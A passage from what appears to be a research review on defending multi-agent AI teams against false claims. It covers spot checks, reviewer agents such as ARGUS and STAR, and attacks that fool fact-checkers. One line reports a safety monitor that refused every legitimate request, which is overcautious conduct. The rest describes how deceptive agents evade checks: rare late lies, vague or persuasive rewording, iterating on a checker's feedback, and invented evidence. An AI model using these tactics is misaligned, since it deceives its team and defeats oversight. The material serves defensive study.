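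The reason is that a bad enough source makes everyone agree on the wrong answer. With a 90% error rate, all nine agents are wrong together in 0.9⁹, or 38.7%, of the cases with a shared problem, which is 3.9% of all cases. Under normal conditions, all nine are right in 0.8⁹, or 13.4%, of cases, which is 12.1% of the total. A unanimous vote is therefore wrong about 3.9 times in 16, or 24% of the time, while a 5–4 vote is wrong about 21% of the time. The value of a check at a given margin is

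(error rate of the majority) − (error rate of the verifier),

so the best rule here checks unanimous votes first and 5–4 votes next. It reduces the error rate to 6.73% with the same number of checks.

These votes are synthetic; Krishnamaneni and Kurni ran no agents. To use the best rule, a developer must know how often agents share a bad source and how badly it misleads them. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest estimating this from a sample of cases with known answers, drawn from both close and unanimous votes. Without such a sample, a rule that checks only disagreements could miss the claims that have already convinced the whole team.

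Random checks do not require this knowledge, and an attacker can't predict them. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, study them in simulated teams of robots that map an area, where one compromised robot reports false measurements. Its neighbours can measure a place again, but each repeat uses up part of a limited budget. If neighbour j makes sⱼ random re-checks and chooses each time from at most Eⱼ reports, the chance that somebody re-checks a particular report is at least

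1 − ∏ (1 − 1/Eⱼ)^sⱼ,

where the product runs over all the neighbours. With three neighbours who each choose from 30 reports, three checks apiece give at least a 26% chance, and ten apiece give 64%. Reports made late in the task have a lower chance, because fewer checks remain.

When checks are scarce, a deceptive agent can do the most damage without raising suspicion by telling a few very large lies in the reports least likely to be re-checked, but when checks are common, it does better to make many small changes that look like measurement noise. A claim about somebody's profession has no obvious equivalent of these small changes, but the result for scarce checks probably carries over to text. An agent that lies only once, late in a task and about something important, would be hard to catch with occasional spot checks. A team should therefore keep some of its checking budget for the end of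 a task and always check claims that would do serious harm if false.

In Anand and Pappas's experiments, robots controlled by language models showed no bias in which reports they re-checked, but they made an unpredictable number of checks. This is a good reason to set the number in ordinary code.

A fixed share of random checks may also keep agents more honest. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines models that report which factors influenced a decision. In its simulation, a rational agent left out real factors when the chance of a check depended on what it reported, and it reported truthfully again once some checks took place regardless of its report. Five language models shifted in the same direction, though less clearly. If only certain kinds of claim trigger a check, an agent may learn to leave them out, and the checker can't examine claims that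 aren't in the message.

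## Reviewing agents and warnings that use no outside evidence

Searching is often the most resource-intensive part of a check. A team can skip it by having a model judge messages from its parametric knowledge alone. The judge can be an extra reviewing agent or the agent that receives the message. Ju and colleagues proposed something like the second option, instructing ordinary agents to examine new information more critically. Self-review, in which the sender judges its own message, did badly in Xie and colleagues' tests, but results from three other experiments on live teams were more mixed.

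### Correcting messages by what they steer towards

*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer called ARGUS. It also describes MisinfoTask, a set of 108 realistic team tasks for testing how agents cope with false information. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, attacks reduced the success rate of undefended teams from 87.5% to 67.7% and raised a score for how strongly the false information affected the team's work from 1.28 to 4.71.

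ARGUS first chooses which channels to monitor, where a channel is a link that carries messages from one agent to another. At the start there are no messages to analyse, so it ranks the channels by their position in the team's graph. For example, a channel that joins two halves of a team can carry a false claim to more agents than a channel between two close neighbours with many other connections. Once the agents start exchanging messages, ARGUS also takes into account how often each channel is used and how similar its messages are to the suspected goal of the false information.

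A corrective agent supplies that suspected goal. It checks claims in the watched channels against its model's stored knowledge, infers what the false ones are steering the team towards, and rewrites the misleading parts. Suppose one agent in a team planning a sports event writes that Kenny Lofton was a professional football player. The corrective agent might infer that the message is steering the team towards a football clinic, and correct "football" to "baseball". ARGUS could then look more closely at a channel where two other agents are discussing goalposts, even if neither has mentioned Lofton. This could help with errors that have changed form, which a search for the original claim would miss.

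ARGUS increased task success under attack by an average of about 10.33% and reduced the misinformation score by about 28.17%. The first figure appears to be a relative increase, because the preprint's results for four models show an average gain of only about seven percentage points. The gains ranged from 3.6 points (80.7% to 84.3%) to 11 points (67.4% to 78.4%). If these teams had also lost about 20 points to the attacks, ARGUS recovered a little over a third of the loss. A 28% reduction would lower the misinformation score from 4.71 to about 3.4, still far above the 1.28 of teams that were not attacked.

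These results provide little evidence about ARGUS's method of choosing channels, because it monitored all of them but one. The choice would matter much more if a developer could monitor only a few channels.

### Correcting messages sentence by sentence

A false claim may be harder to resist when several agents support it. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested teams of five agents, two of them malicious, that discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds and then voted. There were 400 questions each on general knowledge, common sense and logic. In one condition, the malicious agents worked separately. In another, each could see what its ally had written and either supported that argument or added a new one.

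Undefended teams answered 35.7% of questions correctly when the malicious agents worked separately and 30.3% when they cooperated. Most of the difference came from GPT-5-Nano, whose accuracy fell by nearly 12 points on average. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell by only about one point, but its score on the logic questions couldn't drop much further because it was below 5% even against separate attackers. Two malicious agents can't outvote three honest ones, so in many of these failures at least one honest agent must have ended up with a wrong answer.

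Luo and colleagues' defence, STAR, splits each agent's message into sentences after every round. A language model labels all the sentences in one call, using no outside source. It marks each as correct or false, gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and writes a correction for the false ones. The agent's suspicion score for that round is

Ω = Σ ρₘ,

where the sum runs over the sentences labelled false and ρₘ is the model's confidence in its label for sentence m. If Ω exceeds a threshold, STAR rewrites the message to include the corrections and leaves the agent out of the final vote. The rewritten message also explains each error, which may help the other agents recognise the same falsehood when an ally repeats it.

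In one example, the question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The right answer was "concert", but the malicious agent argued for "building". Its first two sentences described how a stadium's power supply supports a show, and STAR accepted both with confidence of at least 0.90. In the third, the agent concluded that the most fundamental condition for the event was the building's reliance on electricity. STAR labelled this false, but with a confidence of only 0.40. A web search would probably not have helped, because the sentence is wrong about what matters in the question and contains no checkable error about stadiums.

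Luo and colleagues attribute the low confidence to a known tendency of language models to be overconfident when confirming truths and hesitant when identifying falsehoods. A low threshold can compensate for this. STAR corrected the stadium message, which had a suspicion score of only 0.40, so the threshold must have been lower. But a low threshold also makes it easier to exclude an honest agent, especially one that writes at length, because the score adds up over sentences.

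STAR identified more than 70% of the malicious agents with every model and type of question, but Luo and colleagues don't report how often it wrongly flagged honest agents. The effect on the team's answers is a better measure because it includes the harm from wrongly excluding honest agents. The table averages the results over the three models and three types of question.

| Defence | Correct answers, separate attackers | Correct answers, cooperating attackers | Tokens per question |
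|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 30% | 17,707 |
| Challenger & Inspector | 48% | 43% | 24,720 |
| ARGUS | 49% | 48% | 135,630 |
| BlindGuard | 56% | 48% | not given |
| G-Safeguard | 57% | 59% | not given |
| STAR | 70% | 70% | 36,029 |

Challenger & Inspector adds agents that question and correct messages. BlindGuard and G-Safeguard analyse the graph of who talks to whom to isolate suspicious agents. STAR raised the share of correct answers by an average of 36.8 points and reduced the share of questions on which the team chose the attackers' answer by 45.2 points. When attackers cooperated, its advantage over ARGUS was 22 points, and it used about a quarter as many tokens. ARGUS used more than seven times as many tokens as an undefended team, so a defence without search can still use many tokens.

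STAR's own developers ran the comparison, and they used short questions rather than the longer tasks ARGUS was built for. STAR also did worse than G-Safeguard on the logic questions with GPT-5-Nano and cooperating attackers, reaching 41% compared with 52%. Checking each sentence by itself may work less well for logic, because a conclusion can fail to follow even when every sentence is acceptable.

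Luo and colleagues also removed parts of STAR to see which ones mattered. With cooperating attackers, excluding suspicious agents from the vote without correcting their messages raised the average from 30% to 42%, while correcting the messages but letting every agent vote raised it to 63%. A correction can reach honest agents during the discussion, whereas excluding a malicious agent from the vote does not help the honest agents it has already convinced.

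### One sentence of warning

A team could also warn its agents instead of using a reviewer. Becker and colleagues tried this in the three-agent debates described earlier, where some or all of the agents had read a false statement. They added a sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that any extra information might be wrong and asking the agent to check it against its own knowledge and the task. The warning didn't identify the false statement and required no extra model calls.

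It helped most when all three agents had read the false statement. Accuracy then rose by up to 0.18 under voting and up to 0.28 under consensus, where the last speaker's answer counts. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The table shows the voting results for two of the three tasks, with each debate run once.

| Model and task | No false statement | All three misled | All three misled, with warning |
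|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3, moral questions | 90.4% | 43.0% | 53.5% |
| GLM-4.7, moral questions | 87.7% | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-OSS, moral questions | 88.6% | 42.1% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.3, factual questions | 51.0% | 37.8% | 41.8% |
| GLM-4.7, factual questions | 48.0% | 24.5% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS, factual questions | 54.1% | 28.6% | 44.9% |

The one-sentence warning recovered between about a fifth and two-thirds of the lost accuracy in these cases, though the smallest gain, for Llama-3.3 on the factual questions, could be due to chance. On the moral questions, the warned teams still scored at least 23 points lower than teams that had read nothing false.

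When only one agent had read the statement, the warning made less difference under voting. It raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on the commonsense questions, and on the moral questions for GPT-OSS. In the other cases, the two honest agents usually won the vote even without the warning.

Becker and colleagues tested whether a warning also makes agents reject true information. They gave agents the warning along with either a true statement or no statement. Under voting, accuracy changed by between −0.06 and +0.03, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. Each task had only about 100 to 150 questions, so the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points, but the warning didn't stop the teams from working.

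In Hu's experiments, by contrast, marking an authorisation as unverified led one safety monitor to refuse every legitimate request. One likely reason is that Becker and colleagues' agents could try to answer each question without the extra statement, while a monitor can't work out from general knowledge whether a manager has approved a contractor's access. A warning is probably safest where agents have another way to reach the answer, but many messages in a working team are sent because the recipient has no other source for the information.

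### A verifier that came too late

Becker and colleagues also tested an extra agent, a verifier with no search tool. It read the whole debate once, listed every factual claim that the question itself didn't support, and judged from its own knowledge whether each was plausible or doubtful. It was not allowed to solve the task or suggest an answer. The other agents received its report when they gave their final answers and voted.

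The verifier changed between 2% and 25% of final answers but never clearly improved accuracy. Becker and colleagues repeated the last stage of the same debates with and without the verifier's report. On the moral questions, the report reduced Llama-3.3's accuracy from 84.2% to 77.2% and GLM-4.7's from 84.2% to 76.3%. However, the repeat without the report happened to score higher than the original votes. Compared with those votes, the drops were only 2.6 and 5.3 points, which could be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the verifier didn't help than that it did harm.

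Becker and colleagues blame the timing, since the report arrived after the agents had stated their solutions. Their procedure supports this explanation. Before voting, each agent had to extract its final answer from what it had already written, without changing the text. The agents were asked to take the report into account, but this step gave them little room to reconsider. They then voted only on the answers already proposed, so if all three had settled on the same wrong answer, the report could hardly correct it.

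Agents also seldom abandon a wrong answer once they have given it. In Becker and colleagues' five-agent debates on the commonsense questions, only 10% to 36% of misled agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues found that correcting messages between rounds helped far more than intervening at the vote.

Besides timing, these reviewers differed in what they gave the other agents. STAR provided a corrected statement, while Becker and colleagues' verifier provided only a list of doubts. That list could include honest arguments, because the verifier treated any fact an agent brought in from outside the question as unsupported. Sound arguments on moral questions often need such facts.

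The verifier also had less opportunity to help than the warning. Becker and colleagues tested it only in debates where one of the three agents had read the false statement, whereas the warning's largest gains came when all three had. With only one misled agent, the warning did little for two of the three models on the moral questions, changing accuracy by −2.6 points for Llama-3.3 and +0.9 for GLM-4.7. A fair test of timing would run the same verifier after the first round and again before the vote, with the same number of misled agents. Becker and colleagues leave remedies that enter the discussion as an open question.

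### What a model can't judge from memory

All these methods have a model compare a message with what it already knows. For ARGUS, Li and colleagues define misinformation as information that contradicts the model's own knowledge. They also built MisinfoTask around facts that a trained model should know, so their results cover the cases where ARGUS is most likely to work. They acknowledge that ARGUS does not cover time-sensitive external information. Luo and colleagues likewise leave the use of external knowledge to future work.

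Such a reviewer therefore usually cannot check recent, local or obscure facts. Nothing in its training would help it check a false report of yesterday's sales, or the contact list that o3 invented in AI Village. Ju and colleagues' tests showed that small models may not know even well-documented facts.

A reviewer with outdated knowledge can also make true messages false. Suppose a company appointed a new chief executive last week and an agent correctly names her. If the reviewer's model finished training before the appointment, her name contradicts the model's stored knowledge. By ARGUS's definition the message is misinformation, and the corrective agent might replace her name with her predecessor's. Every later agent would then receive the wrong name, just as if an attacker had changed it.

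A verdict of "not enough evidence" would reduce this risk, but STAR labels every sentence either correct or false. It does report its confidence, so a developer could send uncertain claims to a search. The stadium example suggests caution about relying on that confidence, because a model that is underconfident about falsehoods and overconfident about truths may label an unfamiliar false claim correct with high confidence. Claims about dates, prices, software versions or current office-holders are often easy to recognise, so a simple rule could send them to a search regardless of the model's confidence.

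A reviewer may know the relevant fact and still not use it. Becker and colleagues cite a digital forensics study by Trivedi in which models assessed an investigator's interpretation of file timestamps. The interpretation depended on the unsupported premise that Windows 10 by default no longer records when a file was last opened. The models had the knowledge to object, but most confirmed the interpretation without questioning the premise. If the message had been split into separate claims, the models would at least have been asked to judge that premise separately.

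Reviewing a message again won't supply facts the reviewer lacks. A larger model would have been trained on more facts, and models stronger than GPT-5-Nano or Llama-3.3 might be considerably better reviewers. But they would still lack information about events after their training and records that only one other agent has seen.

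## Persuasive rewording of false claims

A checker can have the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict because of a message's wording. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite claims using techniques from a published list of propaganda methods, such as slogans, insults, appeals to patriotism and deliberately vague wording. The model had to keep each claim's facts and approximate length. They tested the checkers alone, not as part of a team of agents.

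The list had 23 techniques, but some changed the claims too much to be useful. An annotator checked 690 rewritten claims (30 per technique) against the evidence without seeing the originals. Leite and colleagues dropped any technique that preserved the correct verdict in 80% or fewer of its claims. Appeals to fear preserved it in only 7%, and the evidence could no longer settle the rest. With the 15 techniques they kept, 90% of rewritten claims kept the same verdict, 8% became impossible to settle, and under 2% switched between true and false.

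The claims came from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a later collection whose claims are about three times as long and whose evidence includes tables. Leite and colleagues trained three models to label these claims true or false. They tested each model on the claim alone and on the claim with gold evidence.

They also simulated two attackers. The random attacker picks a technique without any information about the checker. The worst-case attacker can query the checker and, for each claim, uses whichever of the 15 versions pushes the checker furthest towards the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy with gold evidence.

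| Checker and claims | Original wording | Random attacker | Worst-case attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 94.3% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVER | 90.3% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Mistral-7B, FEVER | 91.4% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | 89.4% | 72.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVEROUS | 85.0% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral-7B, FEVEROUS | 88.6% | 76.5% | 21.6% |

Half of the FEVER test claims were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. Rewriting alone did little harm. When Qwen paraphrased the claims neutrally, RoBERTa's accuracy fell only to 91.2%. Swapping in synonyms, the most damaging of the simpler attacks, reduced it to 84.5%.

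### False claims accepted and true claims rejected

These accuracy figures combine evasion, where the checker accepts a false claim, with sabotage, where it rejects a true one. The next table separates the two for RoBERTa on FEVER, counting only claims the model classified correctly in their original wording.

| Error | Random attacker | Worst-case attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, claim alone | 30.6% | 99.6% |
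| Evasion, gold evidence | 7.0% | 75.9% |
| Sabotage, claim alone | 21.7% | 99.8% |
| Sabotage, gold evidence | 39.2% | 100% |

Gold evidence protected well against random evasion but made sabotage more common, so most of the random attacker's damage came from true claims that the checker rejected. One likely reason is that persuasive wording adds details the evidence doesn't mention. If a message says that everyone is celebrating a song's chart position, an encyclopedia may confirm the position but not the celebrations. These checkers judged each claim whole and could answer only true or false. Splitting the message into atomic claims, or allowing a verdict of "not enough evidence", might have prevented many of these errors, but Leite and colleagues tested neither.

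Sabotage could be a problem even without an attacker, because an honest agent that oversells its findings might have them flagged as false. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 20 of them false, if every sender wrote persuasively, a sabotage rate of 39.2% would wrongly flag about 380 of the 980 true claims, while an evasion rate of 7% would let through one or two more false ones.

The worst-case attacker's success at evasion seems to depend largely on the number of attempts. If each of 15 versions had an independent 7% chance of fooling the checker, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

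1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁵ ≈ 66%,

compared with the measured 75.9%. On FEVEROUS, where random evasion succeeded 3.9% of the time, the same calculation gives 45%, and the measured rate was 43.4%. An attacker may therefore need little insight into the checker if it can keep trying.

### Why vagueness does the most harm

Some techniques worked much better than others. In the next table, the first two columns give the share of false claims that RoBERTa accepted despite having gold evidence. The last two come from a separate test of retrieval and give the loss in recall on FEVER, in percentage points. Recall here is the share of the correct Wikipedia pages that appear among the first five search results.

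| Technique | Evasion, FEVER | Evasion, FEVEROUS | Recall lost, keyword search | Recall lost, embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 38% | 15% | 53 | 42 |
| Repetition | 25% | 10% | 9 | 2 |
| Slogan | 7% | 18% | 29 | 23 |
| Appeal to popularity | 5% | 6% | 9 | 1 |
| Insulting labels | 2% | 3% | 10 | 7 |
| Changing the subject | 1% | 1% | 14 | 3 |

Vague wording did the most damage to search and, on average, to judgement. One false claim stated that the Malaysian plover, a bird that nests on beaches, incubates its eggs for 50 days. The rewritten version called the bird "the species" and the beaches "coastal areas", and changed "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months". RoBERTa had correctly rejected the original but accepted this version.

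A keyword search for the new version is less likely to find the right page, because the rarest word, "plover", is gone and the remaining words would match pages about many other animals. In the Lofton example, a sender who replaced his name with "the athlete" would remove most of what identifies the right page. Embedding search handles changed words better, but it can't recover a name that is no longer in the query.

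The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba et al., 2025) describes similar results from earlier work. When researchers rewrote FEVER claims in conversational language, one search tool's recall dropped from 90% to 72.2%. Another attack made retrieval less precise by replacing specific names with general terms, such as "Harvard University" with "university".

After finding the right page, the checker still has to compare the claim with the evidence. According to the evidence, plover eggs take about 30 days to hatch, which plainly contradicts 50 days. To reject the vague version, the checker has to convert a month and a half into about 45 days, then decide whether "approximately" could include 30.

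People also struggle with ambiguous claims. In *AmbiFC* (2021), annotators judged whether Wikipedia passages supported, refuted or were neutral towards such claims. They agreed completely in 63,201 cases. They split between "supported" and "neutral" in 20,366 cases, between "refuted" and "neutral" in 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" in only 6,248. Annotators therefore disagreed more often about whether the evidence settled a claim than about whether the claim was true or false, and a checker with only two verdicts can't report that the evidence is inconclusive.

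Vagueness could also weaken a checker that doesn't search. In the earlier pandas example, Xie and colleagues' message layer caught the wrong version number because the number contradicted the record. If the message had said only "a recent version of pandas", the layer would probably have treated the claim as uncertain and might have forwarded it with a tag.

Insults and distractions rarely got false claims accepted when the checker had gold evidence, probably because they leave the false statement intact, so the checker can still compare it with the evidence. But the extra words make evidence harder to find. On FEVER, they reduced the recall of keyword search by 10 to 20 points.

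Across all 15 techniques, keyword search lost an average of 17 points of recall on FEVER and 16 on FEVEROUS, and embedding search lost 8 and 12. Against the worst-case attacker, recall was at most 9% with either method. Leite and colleagues tested search and judgement separately, so they did not measure the performance of a complete checker, which could fail at either stage. If the search finds nothing useful, the checker is in nearly the same position as a model that sees only the claim. On FEVER, such a model accepted 73% of vaguely worded false claims.

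### Larger models and live search

A developer today could choose a much stronger checker than RoBERTa, a small model from 2019. The Wikipedia claims were also short and isolated, unlike most messages between working agents. But Leite and colleagues showed that training on these collections is not the only cause of the weakness. They gave the claims and gold evidence, with an ordinary instruction, to a Llama-3-8B that had no extra training for fact-checking. Its accuracy on FEVER was 89.3% on the original wording, 77.1% against the random attacker and 15.3% against the worst-case one, almost the same as for the trained version. On FEVEROUS, the worst-case attacker reduced its accuracy to 14.6%, compared with 35.4% for the trained version.

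Small checkers are still relevant to agent teams because the entailment model in Xie and colleagues' message layer does much the same job as the RoBERTa checker. Nobody has reported how well the entailment model handles vague or persuasive messages.

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attacked three fact-checkers that use a large language model to search the web: HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME. GPT-4o rewrote 1,642 real-world claims, about half of them true, to make them harder to search for or reason about without changing the facts. It revised each claim for up to ten rounds against a stand-in checker. The researchers then gave the final versions to the three targets.

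| Checker | Accuracy, original claims | Accuracy, rewritten claims | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% |

After the claims were persuasively reworded, LEMMA and DEFAME performed close to guessing. Simpler attacks, such as misspellings and look-alike characters, succeeded at most 12.1% of the time. The rewording therefore also worked on systems it had not been fitted to, though the success rates don't distinguish evasion from sabotage.

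Ou and colleagues note that their stand-in checker, a version of GPT-4o with web search, often found published fact-checks containing the original claim and its verdict. The checker may no longer find these articles when the claim is reworded. If the target systems also relied on such articles, part of their lost accuracy came from losing access to them. Claims in agents' messages seldom have a published fact-check to find.

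Newer models seem steadier when the rewording isn't meant to fool them. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, tested 11 open models on claims about tables and figures in scientific papers. A language model had rewritten each claim for an ordinary purpose, such as correcting the grammar or matching a conference's style. Few of these changes significantly reduced accuracy, so agents that only polish their messages probably won't cause many wrong verdicts.

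Cautious wording had a more consistent effect. Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times per claim and counted how often it accepted the claim. When the evidence contradicted the claim, a cautious rewrite raised the acceptance rate in all 11 models, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Adding a single hedging word raised it by 1 to 4 points. Most verdicts stayed the same because the models had given nearly the same answer every time before the rewrite, but the verdict could change if a model's answers had already varied. Hedging also made the models accept more true claims, whereas persuasive wording led Leite and colleagues' checkers to reject them.

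A weaker claim is easier to support, so part of this shift is reasonable. When Wu and colleagues removed rewrites that put hedges before numbers or comparisons, the shift remained, which suggests that the models also respond to tone. Their rewriter produced one version of each claim and received no feedback from the checker, so the results give little evidence about an attacker who can keep trying.

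### Is the vaguer claim still the same claim?

Some apparent attacks succeed because the rewritten claim no longer makes the original false statement. "The film came out in 2010" may be false, but "the film came out some time ago" is true, and a checker that accepts it has made no mistake. To examine how often this happens, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrite 400 false FEVER claims in five ways. They counted an attack as valid only if the original false statement could still be recovered from the new text.

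Requiring rewrites to keep the false statement lowered success rates most for those that removed or weakened details. Mistral-7B's rewrites of this kind fooled one checker 78.40% of the time, but only 0.27% of attempts both fooled it and kept the false statement. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 41.07% to 2.13%. The requirement had less effect on GPT-4.1's more complex rewrites, which fooled a second, older checker 57.10% of the time and did so while keeping the false statement in 51.66% of attempts.

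This is a serious objection to the results on vague wording. Leite and colleagues required only that the rewritten claim keep its correct verdict, and 28 of the 30 vague claims they examined did so. Many of those claims would probably fail Cen and colleagues' rule, because nobody can recover "50 days" from "approximately one and a half months". The sample of 30 is also small. But in a team of agents, the harm depends on what the recipient does with the message. Someone planning a visit to see plover chicks would still arrive about two weeks late, although a program that needs an exact number might stop and request one. And if a vague message is harmless because it contains almost no information, the attacker gains little by getting it past the checker.

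Ou and colleagues controlled for changes of meaning, using automatic comparisons and human checks. Without the check that ran during rewriting, the share of verdicts that changed rose slightly, from 42.1% to 43.3%, but the share of valid attacks fell from 36.6% to 23.1%. Counting only changed verdicts could therefore make a worse attack look better.

### What a rejected sender can learn

The worst-case attacker needs to find out which wording works, and a checker's true-or-false verdicts may be enough. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that revises a claim using only those verdicts. With ten queries per claim, it succeeded 46.92% of the time on average against four checkers, two of them commercial services. Earlier methods reached at most 26.56% on the same checkers.

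An explanation may help an attacker even more. In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024), GPT-4o introduced errors into 431 news stories, then revised them over six rounds. In each round, a checker with access to other news articles explained why the current version seemed false, and GPT-4o used the explanation in its next attempt. The checker's chance of rating a random true story as more plausible than a random false one fell from 82.4% after the first round to 64.9% after the last. With Google search in place of the news collection, it fell from 93.1% to 86.1%. The explanations were only part of the cause, because the process also kept the most plausible of several candidates each time. GPT-4o could also change which facts were false, so the experiment did not test wording alone.

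Telling a sender why the checker rejected its claim seems to bring that sender closer to the worst-case attacker, although this is an inference because none of these experiments involved a live team. Xie and colleagues' message layer sends back evidence with a rejected message. An honest agent needs that evidence, but a compromised agent could use it to reword the claim so that the evidence no longer clearly contradicts it. Even without an explanation, a sender with a 7% chance of success per attempt would have about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

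The message layer's limit on retries should help if it is strict. The layer could also compare each new version with the claim it rejected, and treat a vaguer restatement as the same claim until the sender supplies new evidence. Or it could send the correct value directly to the recipient, as Singh and Pawar suggest for financial figures, so the team doesn't depend on the sender to rewrite the message.

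Becker and colleagues found that style hardly changes how often agents accept a false statement. If this holds for most styles, an attacker can choose whichever one works best on the checker without making the claim less convincing to the team.

### Making claims specific enough to check

The most direct way to counter vague wording is to restore the missing details before searching. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) proposes a similar step for checking citations, where a model first rewrites each claim into a form better suited to the check. In a team of agents, the conversation may supply the details. If another agent had asked about the Malaysian plover, the checker could replace "the species" with the bird's name.

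Cen and colleagues' results give some idea of how much this could help. They took 40 rewrites that had fooled a checker by altering or weakening the false claim, and had GPT-4.1 restore what was missing. Only nine of the repaired versions still fooled the same checker. But GPT-4.1 received a diagnosis based on the original claim, which a guardian agent wouldn't have. If a guardian guesses a missing number, it may check a claim that nobody made.

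Context doesn't always settle what a claim means. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) describes annotators who checked medical claims from social media, such as a patient's statement that pineapple juice is "good for sinus issues". The researchers added structured descriptions to narrow the possible meanings, but the annotators still struggled to agree, partly because they couldn't tell what the patient had intended.

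Bethany and colleagues found that simplifying the text before checking it reduced their attack's success by up to 65.18%. This should work best against complicated sentences that still contain all the facts. It is less likely to help with a short, vague claim, because simpler wording won't restore a missing name or date.

A checker can also refuse to judge vague claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) sorts statements into verifiable, ambiguous and unverifiable, and tells the model to avoid "verifiable" when in doubt. *AVeriTeC* gave its annotators a "Claim Too Vague" label for disputed cases, with "Ohio is the best state" as an example. In a team of agents, unlike in these projects, the checker can ask the sender what it meant. A deceptive sender would then have to commit to a specific claim that the checker can test, or give up the claim.

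The rule would need some tolerance, because many accurate statements are approximate. The plover evidence gives the incubation period as "about 30 days", so a checker that rejected every rounded number would reject a faithful summary of its own source. Requiring precision only when the recipient's next step depends on it would be more practical.

Leite and colleagues suggest richer evidence as a defence. FEVEROUS supplies an average of four pieces of evidence per claim, compared with 1.6 for FEVER, and vague wording succeeded 15% of the time on FEVEROUS, compared with 38% on FEVER. But FEVEROUS claims are also longer, so more details may survive rewriting. The extra evidence also didn't help against every technique, since slogans succeeded more often on FEVEROUS and the success rate of random sabotage rose from 39.2% to 44.9%.

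A checker might also do better with a guide to the persuasion techniques. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) maps those used in 214,646 fact-checked claims. A language model given the resulting guide and a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't prove a claim false became better at telling true claims from machine-written false ones about events after its training. The reminder could be especially useful against sabotage, but the guide doesn't supply the details missing from a vague claim.

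Ou and colleagues propose, but did not test, training checkers on pairs of original and reworded claims and checking the search queries for errors. Leite and colleagues caution that training on such pairs may not restore a checker's accuracy. In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues counted 38 kinds of attack on the wording or content of claims. They found defences against only ten, and replacing a name with a general term was not one of them.

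## Fabricated evidence sent along with a claim

Vague wording gives a checker too little to test, but a sender can also invent detailed evidence, such as a quotation, a named expert or a survey. Ju and colleagues found that invented evidence made the one model that otherwise resisted false answers much more likely to accept them. Such evidence is hardest to check when it contradicts nothing on record. If a sender claims that an astronomer said something to a regional television station last Tuesday, a checker will find nothing in an encyclopedia to contradict it, whether or not the interview took place.

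### How far invented evidence moves a model

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called MisBelief. GPT-4.1 turned true news articles into 4,800 false claims, 200 at each of three difficulty levels in each of eight subjects. An easy claim contains a plain error, and a medium one mixes true and false details. A hard claim stays close to the article but shifts its conclusion or leaves out something important.

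GPT-4.1 also wrote three short pieces of evidence for each claim, implying that the claim was true without saying so. Over several rounds, it revised them to remove whatever made them look doubtful. The models under test then rated each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). The table shows the average ratings for the hard claims.

| Model | Claim alone | With first-draft evidence | With evidence revised three times |
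|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Across all models and levels of difficulty, belief rose by an average of 93%. This percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1. GPT-5's belief in easy claims rose by 140%, but only from 1.19 to 2.86, a smaller change in points than for hard claims. The share of claims scored above the midpoint is more informative. For GPT-5, this share was about 5% of hard claims without evidence and 74% with it. Belief also rose for 250 false claims from existing collections, where revised evidence raised GPT-5's average from 1.65 to 3.02.

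The first drafts of the fabricated evidence had little effect and made GPT-5 slightly more doubtful. They read like comments on social media and averaged 23 words. The revised pieces averaged 51 words and more often gave a date or named a well-known news organisation, so it's unclear from the experiment whether they worked because they were better argued or because they looked like professional reporting. The number of pieces mattered less, since a single revised piece raised GPT-5's belief by 85%.

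Two misinformation specialists also found the evidence fairly convincing. They rated 200 pieces for credibility, giving them an average of 3.79 out of 5 and scoring 89.5% of them at 3 or higher. However, a 3 meant "somewhat trustworthy but not fully convincing", and the instructions discouraged the specialists from using search engines. The ratings show that the pieces read like real reporting, but not that they would still seem credible to someone who tried to trace their sources.

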